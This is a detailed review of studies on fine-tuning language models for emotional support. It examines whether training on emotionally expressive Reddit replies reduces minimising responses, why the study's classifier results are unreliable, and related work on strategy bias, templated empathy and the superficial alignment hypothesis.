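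To look for signs of how seekers reacted, the researchers used their classifier to grade about 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife, where seekers can "like" a reply. Replies with strong emotional reactions or interpretations got 45% more likes from seekers than replies without them. Replies with strong explorations got 44% fewer likes but 47% more answers, perhaps because people respond to a question by answering it. The empathy labels are therefore related to how seekers respond. But a like is a small gesture, and supporters who write warmly may differ from others in other ways that attract likes.

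Kumar and colleagues compared outsiders' ratings with seekers' own in one of their datasets, where seekers had rated replies on qualities such as how much a reply made them feel understood. On most of these questions, crowdworkers agreed with seekers more than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11, though neither figure is high. Kumar and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers' and seekers' ratings may be similar only because both groups rate generously, perhaps out of politeness.

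Even outsiders disagree about whether a remark is dismissive. In another of the datasets, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it turns one person's trouble into something everyone experiences. Only one of four crowdworkers agreed. Another thought the remark validated the person's emotions, a third that it demonstrated understanding, and the fourth that it encouraged the person to say more. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding instead. The troubles in this dataset did not belong to real people, so nobody could settle the disagreement by asking the person concerned.

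### How the definition of empathy changes what a model learns

EPITOME at least defines what its annotators should look for. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022), a review of the field, reports that some studies never define empathy, while others use the word interchangeably with sympathy or nearly equate it with recognising emotions.

Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, tested whether these differences matter in practice. They took 18 tasks from nine datasets, including predicting EPITOME's grades, naming the emotion behind a conversation and identifying counselling techniques. If all the tasks measured much the same thing, training on one should help with another. So for each of the 306 ordered pairs of tasks, they trained a small language model, RoBERTa-base, on the first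 task and then the second, and compared it with a model trained only on the second.

Training on a first task seldom helped and much more often did significant harm. Two of the researchers had also rated each task from 1 to 5 on how detailed its definition of empathy was and how directly its labels matched that definition. For instance, a dataset of condolences scored 5 for its six-dimensional definition but only 2 for its labels, which combine all six dimensions into a single number. Differences in these two ratings predicted the effect of the first task better than anything else the researchers tried, including the amount of data and the similarity of the texts.

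EPITOME scored 3 out of 5 on both. Lahnala and colleagues class it as "abstract" because it separates emotional from cognitive empathy but then has an outsider rate each as none, weak or strong. Training on another task first did not significantly improve performance on any of the abstract tasks, even within EPITOME, where the replies are the same and only the question changes. A model trained only to grade interpretations scored 0.63 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while one trained first to grade emotional reactions scored 0.56. Every other first task also lowered the score, so training on emotional reactions was not unusually harmful, but it evidently did not help the model recognize understanding.

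These models graded replies rather than writing them, so the experiment cannot directly show what a chatbot learns from the same data. The models may also have made little use of the seekers' messages. Lahnala and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Lee and colleagues that models for identifying empathy tend not to use the seeker's message even when they receive it.

In Almajed and ALdayel's experiment, the definition of empathy had a more direct effect because it determined which replies each model would learn to imitate. If they had sorted the same Reddit replies by interpretation, "This must be terrifying" would have gone into the strong set and "Everything will be fine" into the weak one.

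## What happened when models were fine-tuned on emotional reactions

In their last experiment, Almajed and ALdayel tested whether fine-tuning on empathetic dialogue makes misguided positivity less likely. They fine-tuned two models in two ways each and had all four versions answer the same 745 Reddit posts their annotators had worked on. Then they measured how many of the replies were minimising, dismissive or unrealistic. People had labelled the earlier replies, but a classifier labelled the new ones, and it made so many errors in its own test that the results are hard to interpret.

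### Training the four models

Almajed and ALdayel fine-tuned two models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already chat, and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had only been pretrained. They trained one copy of each on the "strong" set, 1,047 Reddit replies with an emotional reaction, and another copy on the "weak" set, 1,047 replies without one. The training settings were apparently the same, so any difference between the two copies of a model should come from the replies each was trained on.

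The researchers used LoRA with a rank of 16, so the two thin matrices behind each correction are 16 numbers wide. To save memory, they stored the frozen original weights in a 4-bit format. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, rose to 0.0002 over the first two updates. During training, they switched off a random tenth of the inputs to the corrections (a dropout rate of 0.1), a common guard against memorising the examples.

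It is unclear how long the training lasted. The paper's table of settings gives a value of 20 for "Epochs training steps", which could mean 20 epochs (full passes through the training set) or 20 steps (single updates, each based on a small batch of examples). In 20 epochs, a model would be trained on every reply 20 times, against five for Liu and colleagues' models, and it might start to reproduce Reddit comments from memory. Twenty steps would be a very short run, and would need batches of at least 53 replies to cover the set even once. The paper gives no batch size, but its warm-up of two updates suits a run of 20 updates better than one of many hundreds, so 20 steps seems more likely. If so, some of the minimising language may be left over from before the fine-tuning.

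Each training example began with an instruction to be "a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant", followed by the seeker's post and the Reddit reply to imitate. Llama's examples used its usual chat format, and Mistral's used simple headings such as "Input text" and "Response". The instruction was the same for both training sets and didn't mention distress or support, so the models could learn what kind of reply to write only from the examples.

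### The published results

The four models wrote 2,980 replies in all, and the paper's text gives these shares:

| Model and type of concern | Minimising, after "strong" training | No misguided positivity, after "weak" training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, mild | 62.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama, severe | 53.4% | 54.2% |

Dismissive and unrealistic replies each stayed below 5% in every setting. The results for Llama on mild concerns and Mistral on severe ones appear only in a bar chart, without numbers.

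The table compares different labels, but the gap in minimising can be estimated because the bars appear to add up to 100%. If 58.4% of Mistral's replies to mild concerns were free of misguided positivity after weak training, at most 41.6% were minimising, which is at least 20.5 percentage points lower than after strong training. For Llama on severe concerns, the gap is at least 7.6 points. Either gap could be up to 10 points larger, depending on how many replies were dismissive or unrealistic.

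Almajed and ALdayel report no significance tests or repeated training runs for this experiment. With about 300 labelled replies in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap of 20 points. But if there were no real difference, a gap of 7.6 points or more would still occur about 6% of the time.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning improved the models moderately, with less unrealistic optimism and more neutral replies, but that minimising remained widespread. They suggest that emotionally intense examples make a model more inclined to offer general affirmations and surface-level reassurance, while milder examples encourage more cautious language. They therefore think that training on emotional wording alone is not enough to make replies supportive.

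There is a good case for this reading. In the results with published numbers, both Llama and Mistral showed more minimising when trained on replies with more expressed emotion, even though the models come from different companies and differ in size, and only one was a chat model beforehand. The replies in the strong set could explain this. Most of them probably only hint at a feeling, as "Everything will be fine" does, so a model that imitates them should end up writing generic reassurance. If the effect is real, adding this kind of emotional data to make a chatbot more supportive could make it less supportive.

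### No figures for the models before training

The paper does not show that fine-tuning reduced anything, because it has no figures for the same models before fine-tuning. Its appendix includes a prompt for the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so Almajed and ALdayel may have tested that model, but they report no results for it.

The models trained on the weak set cannot serve as the baseline, because they were fine-tuned too. The published results fit several possible baselines for the original Mistral. If 30% of its replies to mild concerns would have been minimising, both kinds of training raised that share. If the share was 50%, strong training raised it and weak training lowered it, and if it was 70%, both lowered it.

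The only untuned model in the study is the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, whose replies people labelled. Minimising made up about a fifth of its labels for mild concerns and a third for severe ones. The shares after strong training were much higher, at 62.1% and 53.4%, but this comparison can't show that training caused the increase either, because the model and the labelling method also changed.

The claimed drop in unrealistic optimism has the same problem. Llama 3.2 1B's replies were hardly ever unrealistically optimistic before training, so a share "below 5%" afterwards is no evidence of a drop. A drop in dismissive replies is more plausible, since the model wrote more of them before training, at least for severe concerns. However, the classifier missed 60% of the dismissive replies in its own test, so a low count may only reflect such misses. Almajed and ALdayel also write that fine-tuning generally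 improved replies to mild concerns, although the highest rate of minimising they report was for those concerns.

The researchers could have run the original Llama on the same posts as a baseline. This would have worked less well for Mistral, because a model with only pretraining may continue a post instead of answering it. For both models, they could also have trained a third copy on 1,047 replies drawn at random from the same dataset, to separate the effect of expressed emotion from the effect of imitating Reddit users.

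### The classifier that labelled the replies

The classifier is an ensemble of two smaller language models, DeBERTa and MentalBERT, which score texts instead of writing them. It averages their scores for each of the four labels. Almajed and ALdayel trained each model on 80% of the 1,490 replies that people had labelled and tested the ensemble on the other 20%. Because some labels were rare, they used focal loss, which gives more weight to examples that a model classifies poorly.

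The annotators had often disagreed about severe concerns, so a classifier trained on their labels cannot be expected to distinguish those concerns more clearly. The classifier's highest scores were also lower and more variable for the severe posts.

The classifier can process only 128 tokens at a time, or roughly 95 words. The paper does not specify whether those tokens include the seeker's post. Without the post, the classifier cannot judge whether "this will pass" fits the seeker's situation, but including a long post could leave little room for the reply.

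The ensemble's macro F1 was 0.52. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of replies given a label that deserve it, with recall $R$, the share of replies deserving the label that get it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the four labels. The ensemble outperformed the alternatives the researchers tried, which ranged from simple word-based methods to DeBERTa alone, at 0.49.

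The ensemble handled the two most common labels poorly, which the average does not show. In an appendix, Almajed and ALdayel report that it gave the "minimising" label to 88.9% of the replies that did not deserve it (the false positive rate) and failed to give it to 1.9% of those that did (the false negative rate). For "none", the rates were 91.7% and 1.9%.

The table below shows counts of replies reconstructed from these rates, because the paper gives only rates. The counts reproduce all eight of the ensemble's published error rates and its average precision of 0.45, recall of 0.72 and F1 of 0.52.

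| Label | Test replies that deserved it (of 298) | Correctly given | Wrongly given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising | 108 | 106 | 169 |
| None | 154 | 151 | 132 |
| Dismissive | 30 | 12 | 44 |
| Unrealistic | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The ensemble labelled 275 of the 298 test replies as minimising, though only 108 were. It also labelled 283 as "none", so at least 260 replies received both labels, which are mutually exclusive by definition. DeBERTa on its own gave both labels to every test reply. Almajed and ALdayel acknowledge that their classifiers overuse these labels and "cannot tell the difference between misguided positivity and truly supportive responses".

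A rule that gave every label to every reply, regardless of content, would have a macro F1 of 0.38 on this test. On minimising, the label that matters most to the experiment, the ensemble scored 0.55, hardly better than the rule's 0.53.

### Why the published shares do not fit the error rates

Researchers who know a classifier's error rates can often correct its results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to do this when one language model grades another's answers, and the same arithmetic works for other classifiers. Let $\pi$ be the true share of minimising replies and $p$ the share that the classifier labels as minimising. The labelled replies consist of the minimising ones that the classifier catches and the others that it flags by mistake:

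$$p = (1 - \text{FNR})\,\pi + \text{FPR}\,(1 - \pi)$$

FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. With the ensemble's rates for minimising, this becomes

$$p = 0.981\,\pi + 0.889\,(1 - \pi) = 0.889 + 0.092\,\pi$$

The ensemble would label 88.9% of replies as minimising if none were, and 98.1% if all were. The published shares of 62.1% and 53.4% are far below this range. For "none", the possible range is 91.7% to 98.1%, and the published shares of 58.4% and 54.2% are also far below it.

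The usual correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the equation for $\pi$. For Mistral's 62.1%, it gives

$$\pi = \frac{0.621 - 0.889}{0.092} \approx -2.9$$

A share of minus 290% is impossible, so something other than the true rate of minimising must explain the mismatch. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme case of a judge that approves every answer and so reports 100% accuracy however many are correct. The ensemble came close to this in its test, but the published results do not look like the output of such a classifier. Unless the ensemble behaved very differently on the new replies, Almajed and ALdayel must have turned scores into labels differently for the results than for the test. It is unclear from the paper which method they used, so what follows is inference.

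The published shares may be each label's count divided by the total number of labels, as they apparently are for the human annotations. An ensemble that labelled nearly every reply both "minimising" and "none" would then fill about half of each bar with each label, whatever the replies were like. The published figures look a little like that, but at the tested error rates neither label could make up more than about 52% of the total, and all four published shares are higher. Dismissive labels would also make up more than 6% of every bar, whereas their published shares are below 5%.

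It seems more likely that each reply received only the label with the highest score. The paper's text describes four independent scores and mentions both a fixed threshold of 0.5 and thresholds tuned for each label, but its table of settings lists "averaged softmax scores". Softmax makes a reply's scores add up to one, so at most one label can score above 0.5. The researchers also kept only replies whose highest score was above 0.50, which excluded about a fifth of them (290 of 1,464 for mild concerns and 291 of 1,516 for severe ones). With one label for each remaining reply, the bars would add up to 100% and could take any value.

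If this is right, the published error rates do not apply to the published shares, and nobody has measured the error rates that do. The selection could also have skewed the shares. If it removed a fifth of the trained Mistral's replies before the 62.1% was calculated, the share that minimise among all its replies could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, even if every label were correct. So 62.1% is not a reliable estimate of how often the trained Mistral minimises, and the other published shares are not reliable estimates either.

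### Comparing strong and weak training

The comparison between the two training sets can survive these problems if the ensemble makes errors at the same rates on both sets of replies. Write $S$ for the model trained on strong reactions and $W$ for the one trained on weak reactions. Subtracting one labelled share from the other then gives

$$p_S - p_W = J\,(\pi_S - \pi_W), \qquad J = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

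$J$, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. If $J$ is above zero, the model with more minimising replies also gets more minimising labels, and the true gap between the models is at least as large as the labelled one. On that assumption, strong training produced more minimising replies than weak training, by at least 20 points for Mistral's replies to mild concerns.

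Equal error rates are a strong assumption, though. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which unequal rates reversed a result. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. When a third model judged the answers, Gemma came out 12.7 points behind. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both results with shared error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points.

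The ensemble's $J$ for minimising was also 0.09 in its own test. At that value, the correction turns each percentage point of difference in the labels into about 11 points in the estimate, so even small mismatches in the error rates greatly distort the result. The $J$ of the labelling method behind the published shares is unknown, though it may be better.

The two copies of Mistral began with the same weights and answered the same posts, so a classifier's errors on their replies may be more alike than its errors on Gemma's and Qwen's. But the Mistral copies' training sets differ in how much warmth the replies express. A classifier that relies on wording could mistake warm phrases for minimising and flag more of the harmless replies from the strongly trained copy.

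Suppose that 40% of each copy's replies to mild concerns were minimising and that the classifier caught 80% of those. If it also wrongly flagged 50% of the strongly trained copy's harmless replies and 16% of the other's, the shares flagged as minimising would be 62% and 42%. That would reproduce the published gap even though both copies minimised equally often.

In Fiedler's case study of exam grading, which used two subjects and two judges, such errors put the uncorrected comparisons off by 4 to 18 points. The gap for Mistral is slightly larger than the top of that range, while the gap for Llama could easily fall within it. Grading exam answers is a different task from recognising minimising, so the range is only a rough guide. Still, it makes the Mistral result more believable than the Llama result, which is weak evidence on its own.

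Even if the gap is real, its cause is unclear. Models trained on the weak set may have minimised less because they imitated its many replies that show understanding or ask a question. The lack of expressed emotion may have had little effect.

Human labels would show how often each model minimised. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 human-labelled examples can be enough to estimate a share to within a range of ten points when the judge has error rates of 30% and 10%. For a classifier as weak as the ensemble was in its test, the more robust of the corrections that Fiedler compares relies almost entirely on the human labels, so it would be simpler to have people label a sample of the replies directly. Labelling a hundred replies from each of the four models for each of the two types of concern would take 800 labels, only about half as many as the annotators had already produced for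 the first part of the study.

### Related tests on other models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, either on the same models or on newer or larger ones. Almajed and ALdayel warn that studying only small open models limits comparison with larger or proprietary ones. The chatbots that most people confide in are far larger than a model with 7 billion weights, and their developers have trained them extensively on human judgements of their replies.

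In the closest newer work, *Aligning with Lived Experience*, Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026) did test their models before training. They collected 4,455 posts from mental health forums on Reddit and had GPT-4.1 merge the comments under each post into a single answer. They then fine-tuned three small models (Qwen 3-4B Instruct, Gemma-4-E4B and the medical model MediPhi-Instruct) on these answers and compared each with its untuned version on 668 posts kept out of training.

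The main measure was the share of a reply's recommendations that matched what the forum's members had recommended for similar posts. It rose from 30% to 47% for Qwen and from 32% to 50% for Gemma. MediPhi went from 46% to 48%, a difference within the margin of error. Gemma's replies also moved clearly closer to the reference answers in emotional tone, while the changes for Qwen and MediPhi were too small to be meaningful.

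After fine-tuning, the three models had nearly the same scores for matching the forum's advice. The baselines are needed to see that two had improved greatly and one hardly at all.

Before training, all three models mostly recommended self-soothing and reframing, whatever the problem was. Training moved them towards practical advice and away from strategies for handling emotions. But the researchers labelled 466 of the 668 test posts as calling for emotion-focused help and 233 as calling for problem-focused help (a post could have both labels). Imitating what Reddit users recommend evidently doesn't ensure that a model gives seekers the kind of help they want.

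Chandra and colleagues knew of the work on incongruent positivity, and when they generated bad replies for a further round of preference training, they included misguided positivity among the faults. But they did not count minimising replies before or after training, so their results neither confirm nor refute the earlier experiment. More practical advice could mean more replies like the one about water and walking, or fewer if the advice fits the seeker's situation better.

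*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) compares fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 with the original. Two other language models rated how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the replies were, and the fine-tuned versions scored higher on all three. But a model could have scored higher by minimising the person's problem more, because a reply like "Everything will be fine" is reassuring.

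## Why minimising language can survive emotional training

Minimising language could survive emotional training for several connected reasons. SFT makes a model imitate example replies, whatever effect those replies had on the seeker. Some of the examples minimise, and the labels researchers use to sort them do not distinguish these from the rest. The model may also have had a set way of comforting people before this training, which developers may have reinforced because people who rate replies tend to like it. The evidence is much better for some of these reasons than for others.

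### Copying replies without knowing their effect

The SFT loss does not account for how the seeker responded to the reply. If a widow logs off in tears after reading "stay strong", the loss is the same as if she had written back in relief. Zhao, Sui and colleagues, in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, object that SFT "rigidly trains models on single gold-standard responses", so a model never learns how different strategies compare at the same point in a conversation. Zhang, Shi and colleagues, in *DecoupledESC*, report that common psychological errors persist after SFT on support conversations. Both groups were proposing alternatives to SFT and had reason to stress its faults, but the loss function supports their criticism.

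The seeker's reaction can still influence training through the choice of examples. Liu and colleagues kept ESConv conversations partly because the seeker felt better by the end, and a model that copied only helpful replies would mostly be helpful. But this filter applies to a whole conversation of about 30 messages. If one message used minimising language and the rest made up for it, SFT trains the model on that message as much as on the best question. The EPITOME replies lacked even this filter, because the people who graded them were not the seekers.

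A model can also learn more from examples than their wording. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-4B on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box. When they then asked it other kinds of question, such as what gift to buy, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. The share rose to 94.5% when every training reply also stated that the model always boxes its final answer. Stating the rule evidently helped the behaviour spread. However, adding a neutral sentence that did not mention boxes also raised the share, to 62.5%, and the researchers could not explain why.

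SFT can therefore teach something more general than the examples, at least when the rule is as simple as drawing a box. But forum comments rarely include any rule. Someone who writes "Everything will be fine" doesn't usually explain why they reassured the seeker instead of asking what was wrong.

### Minimising in the examples

A model trained to imitate examples will keep minimising only if some of the examples minimise, and some surely do. About 86% of the "strong" set only hints at a feeling, as "Everything will be fine" does. In Almajed and ALdayel's own Reddit sample, minimising was the most common label on human replies to mild concerns. Supporters on such forums are mostly untrained, and practice does not seem to make up for the lack of training. On TalkLife, Sharma and colleagues found that supporters averaged 1.09 out of 6 for expressed empathy, and that their emotional reactions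 became 36% weaker over three years.

Nobody has counted the minimising replies in the training sets. The nearest comparison is human replies to severe concerns, where minimising made up about a quarter of the labels. At that rate, roughly 280 of the 1,047 strong replies would minimise, and a model that imitated the set faithfully would do so about a quarter of the time. But both published shares of minimising after strong training were over half. Either the strong set contains much more minimising than this estimate, or the classifier overcounted, or the models had another source for it.

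The design of the weak set also allows minimising language, because it includes replies that only give advice, and generic advice counts as minimising. This may be why the models trained on it apparently still minimised fairly often.

### One sentence after two posts

Sorting the replies by emotional reaction could not have removed the minimising ones, because the same sentence can suit one post and minimise another. "There will be other opportunities", like "this will pass", is such a sentence. It is a true and relevant answer to a student who was turned down for a summer internship and wonders whether to apply again next year. But a man of 61 who writes that the factory where he worked for thirty years has closed may never have a job like it again, and the same reply makes the probable end of his working life sound like a setback.

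An EPITOME annotator would probably give the sentence a 1 for emotional reaction both times, since it implies concern without stating it. The coding guide for *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) lists the same sentence, along with "This will pass", as an example of reappraisal, meaning a statement that encourages someone to see their situation differently. The guide classifies "Everyone has feelings like this" as validation, which means conveying that a feeling is understood and makes sense, but Almajed and ALdayel's example of minimising opens with nearly the same words. The guide classifies each phrase by type and does not assess whether it suits the post.

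Sorting by interpretation instead of emotional reaction might not help much. When Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifier without the seekers' posts, its F1 score for grading interpretations fell only from 62.6 to 62.4 out of 100 on Reddit, though it fell from 67.5 to 63.2 on TalkLife. The classifier can recognise "This must be terrifying" as a strong interpretation from the words alone, but checking whether the person is terrified requires the post. It also sometimes misclassified "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation.

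The model that writes the replies, however, is also given the post. If supporters offered "other opportunities" to students but seldom to redundant factory workers, supervised fine-tuning could teach the model that difference without any label. A label based on wording lets unsuitable uses of a phrase into the training set along with suitable ones, but it does not force the model to ignore the situation.

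### The template in chatbots' replies

Chat models already answer distress in a recognisable way before fine-tuning on emotional data. To describe it, Gueorguieva and colleagues divided replies into ten tactics, each a type of phrase identifiable in the text. Seven of these, each labelled with a letter, appear in the template they found.

| Letter | Tactic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
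| V | Validation | "You're not overreacting" |
| P | Paraphrasing | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| E | Empowerment | "You are going to get through this" |
| R | Reappraisal | "This will pass" |
| A | Advice | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| I | Information | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| none | Self-disclosure | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| none | Assistance | "Can I do anything to help?" |
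| none | Questioning | "How are you feeling?" |

In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 each answered the same 101 Reddit posts. For comparison, 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields wrote 290 replies. Human raters marked the tactics phrase by phrase. The second study used 1,000 posts and three newer models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Its human replies were the top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked the tactics.

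The researchers wrote each reply as a string of letters, counting a tactic once if it came several times in a row. They then looked for a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text, that would match as many strings as possible and as much of each string as possible. This is the longest version:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

`^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets mean any one of the letters inside them, `+` means one or more in a row, and `?` means the item is optional. A shorter reply also counts if it reaches the first `[AIP]+` and fits the template up to the reply's last tactic.

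The paper parses a reply that GPT-4 Turbo wrote to someone whose rage over a video game had led to self-harm:

| Part of the template | What the reply contains |
|---|---|
| `X?` | "I'm really sorry to hear that" |
| `[PV]+` | The person's rage in other words, and "It's understandable" |
| `[XE]?` | "but it's concerning that" |
| `[AIP]+` | The extreme reactions and self-harm in other words |
| `[VXER]+` | Approval of noticing the problem, as "an important first step" |
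| `[AIP]+` | Time limits, breathing exercises, physical activity, positive self-talk |
| `[VXER]+` | "it's just a game, and losing is part of the learning process" |
| `[AIP]+` | Advice to talk to someone and to consider professional help |

The reply then continues for a few more sentences, so the template covers 80.8% of it. The reply acknowledges the anger and takes the self-harm seriously enough to suggest a therapist, but it also suggests the person remind themselves that "it's just a game". Someone who is hurting themselves over the game may well hear that as minimising. The template allows this line but doesn't require it, since validation or encouragement would also have fitted there.

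In the first study, the template matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies and 40% of the human ones. In the second, it matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the human ones. When it matched a model's reply, it covered an average of 81% to 92% of the tactics. The second study is the fairer test because the researchers had built the template from the first study's replies.

After the opening, the template allows the seven tactics in almost any order, because it alternates between two groups that together contain all seven letters. A reply fails to match mainly because it opens differently or soon includes self-disclosure, an offer of help or a question. In the second study, 68.2% of the Reddit comments contained self-disclosure, which may account for much of the gap between people and models.

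The lack of questions matters more for minimising than the order of the tactics. The three models in the first study asked a question in only 0.9% to 10.9% of their replies. A model that doesn't ask the factory worker whether he wants another job can only guess whether talk of other opportunities will comfort him. The set-up discouraged questions, though, because each model wrote a single reply of 100 to 150 words. The chatbots in Volpato and colleagues' diary study often asked questions.

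A reply can follow a formula without minimising. Depending on the model, between 89% and 96% of replies contained validation, which is usually close to the opposite of minimising. Those counts include phrases such as "People often feel this way", which can play down a person's trouble. The second study's counts are also less certain, because Claude's labels matched the human ones only moderately well for validation (an F1 of 0.59) and worse for reappraisal (0.45). Most phrases that might minimise would fall under one of these two tactics.

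### Strategy preference bias

Earlier research had found a similar habit in how models choose support strategies. In 2024, Kang, Kim and colleagues tested this on ESConv for *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* They counted how often a model picked one strategy when the human supporter had used another. From these counts they gave each strategy $i$ a preference score $p_i$, using a method that can also rank players from the results of their matches. A strategy scores high if the model often picks it in place of others. The scores average 1, and their spread is the strategy preference bias:

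$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - 1)^2}$$

ESConv has $N = 8$ strategies. $B$ is 0 if the model favours none of them and $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, if all the preference falls on one.

ChatGPT at the time had a bias of 1.38 in its choice of strategies. Asking it to revise its own reply raised the bias to 1.60, and asking it to reason about the seeker's state first raised it to 1.56. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to choose the strategy, leaving ChatGPT only to write the words, and the bias fell to 0.36. So SFT could teach a small model to choose strategies more evenly, even though neither prompt reduced ChatGPT's own bias.

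Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, argue that the bias comes from pretraining as well as from unbalanced fine-tuning data. They also write that SFT increases it, but in their results this depends on what SFT is compared with. On ESConv, Qwen 2.5 7B had a bias of 2.22 with a plain prompt and 1.79 after SFT. Without fine-tuning, the bias was lower still when the prompt contained two worked examples (1.19) or when the model revised its own replies (1.22 and 1.16 for two revision methods). For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT lowered the bias from 2.34 to 1.30. Two worked examples alone lowered it to 0.81, while revision left it higher than SFT did.

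Compared with a plain prompt, SFT made a bigger difference on ExTES, a dataset of ChatGPT-generated conversations that covers 16 strategies. If Zhou and colleagues scaled the scores as Kang and colleagues did, the highest possible bias is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87. Qwen's bias with a plain prompt was 3.87, so practically all its preference would have fallen on one strategy. After SFT, its bias was 1.06. Supervised training can therefore weaken even a very strong preference. However, this training updated all the models' weights, while Almajed and ALdayel trained only a small LoRA correction.

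Part of the bias may also come from making the model choose a single strategy. When *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (2025) let models combine several, the models still favoured some strategies, but no single one dominated. Most models often reassured, reflected feelings, asked questions and made suggestions. DeepSeek-R1 asked questions and made suggestions more often than people did. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and models as supporters, still found that models used a narrower range of strategies than people and relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement.

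None of these studies measured minimising. A model that answered every message with a question would have the highest possible bias but would hardly ever minimise. A model's bias is relevant to minimising only if the model favours generic reassurance and emotional training leaves that preference in place.

### Whether fine-tuning changes only style

Emotional training would leave a model's preference for minimising language in place if fine-tuning changed only the model's style. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this the dominant view and summarises the case for it: about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a pretrained model into a capable assistant, and supervised fine-tuning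 mostly changes the probabilities of words that carry style. On this view, 1,047 warm replies could make a model's reassurance sound warmer without changing when it reassures.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis precise enough to measure. They ask how long a computer program has to be to bring a model up to a given level on a task, when the program can use the model's weights for free:

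$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the level of performance, $\theta$ the weights and $P_\theta$ a program $P$ that can use them. A program may contain a prompt, training examples or a LoRA correction. If a short program is enough to reach $\delta$, the model already contained most of what the task needs. For Olmo3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised accuracy on school maths problems to 72.2%, although no pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6% without help.

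This is good evidence that adapting a model can take very little information, but it does not show that the change is one of style. A rise from under 30% to 72% on maths problems means that the model solves more of them. By the same reasoning, a small adapter might be enough to make a model acknowledge a fear before it reassures, if the model had learned to recognise the fear in pretraining and the examples encouraged that response, though Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test emotional support.

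Others argue that fine-tuning goes deeper. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could gain it from changes to its output layer. Such changes were enough to make replies safe and non-toxic but left a gap on maths and factual questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this definition is too narrow, because a model can already have knowledge that isn't easy to reach from its output layer.

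*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a filter on top of an unchanged model. LoRA freezes those weights and adds a correction that an engineer can later remove, but the correction alters the model's internal calculations while it is in place. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examined such calculations using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The activity as a whole looked much the same after supervised fine-tuning, but the features had changed substantially. Features for computer code changed even when the training had nothing to do with programming.

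The two sides are partly measuring different things, and a change that takes little information can still have large effects. The most relevant evidence for emotional training is how the replies changed. Chandra and colleagues' models shifted from suggesting self-soothing towards giving practical advice, and SFT greatly changed which strategies Zhou and colleagues' models used. De la Fuente and Conmy also found that later training on harmless, unrelated examples could erase a behaviour taught by earlier fine-tuning, so a model's existing behaviour is not always hard to change. It is therefore unlikely that fine-tuning can make only superficial changes to how a model comforts people. A very short run might do no more than that, however, and Almajed and ALdayel's training may have lasted only 20 updates.

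### What raters reward

The habit of comforting may also last because people like the replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues had 500 people rate the replies from their first study for empathy, from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, while the three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. One review that the paper cites found that all 19 of the comparisons it collected favoured AI. *HEART* suggests that models benefit from being consistent, since their replies avoid the bluntness and fatigue that can show in human ones.

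Preference training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of replies people choose. If people choose templated comfort, the model should produce more of it, and any minimising that comes with it would survive. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the ratings compare writers, not templated replies with untemplated ones. Raters may have liked the validation and only tolerated a line like "it's just a game". They were also bystanders, and the replies they liked may not comfort the person seeking support.

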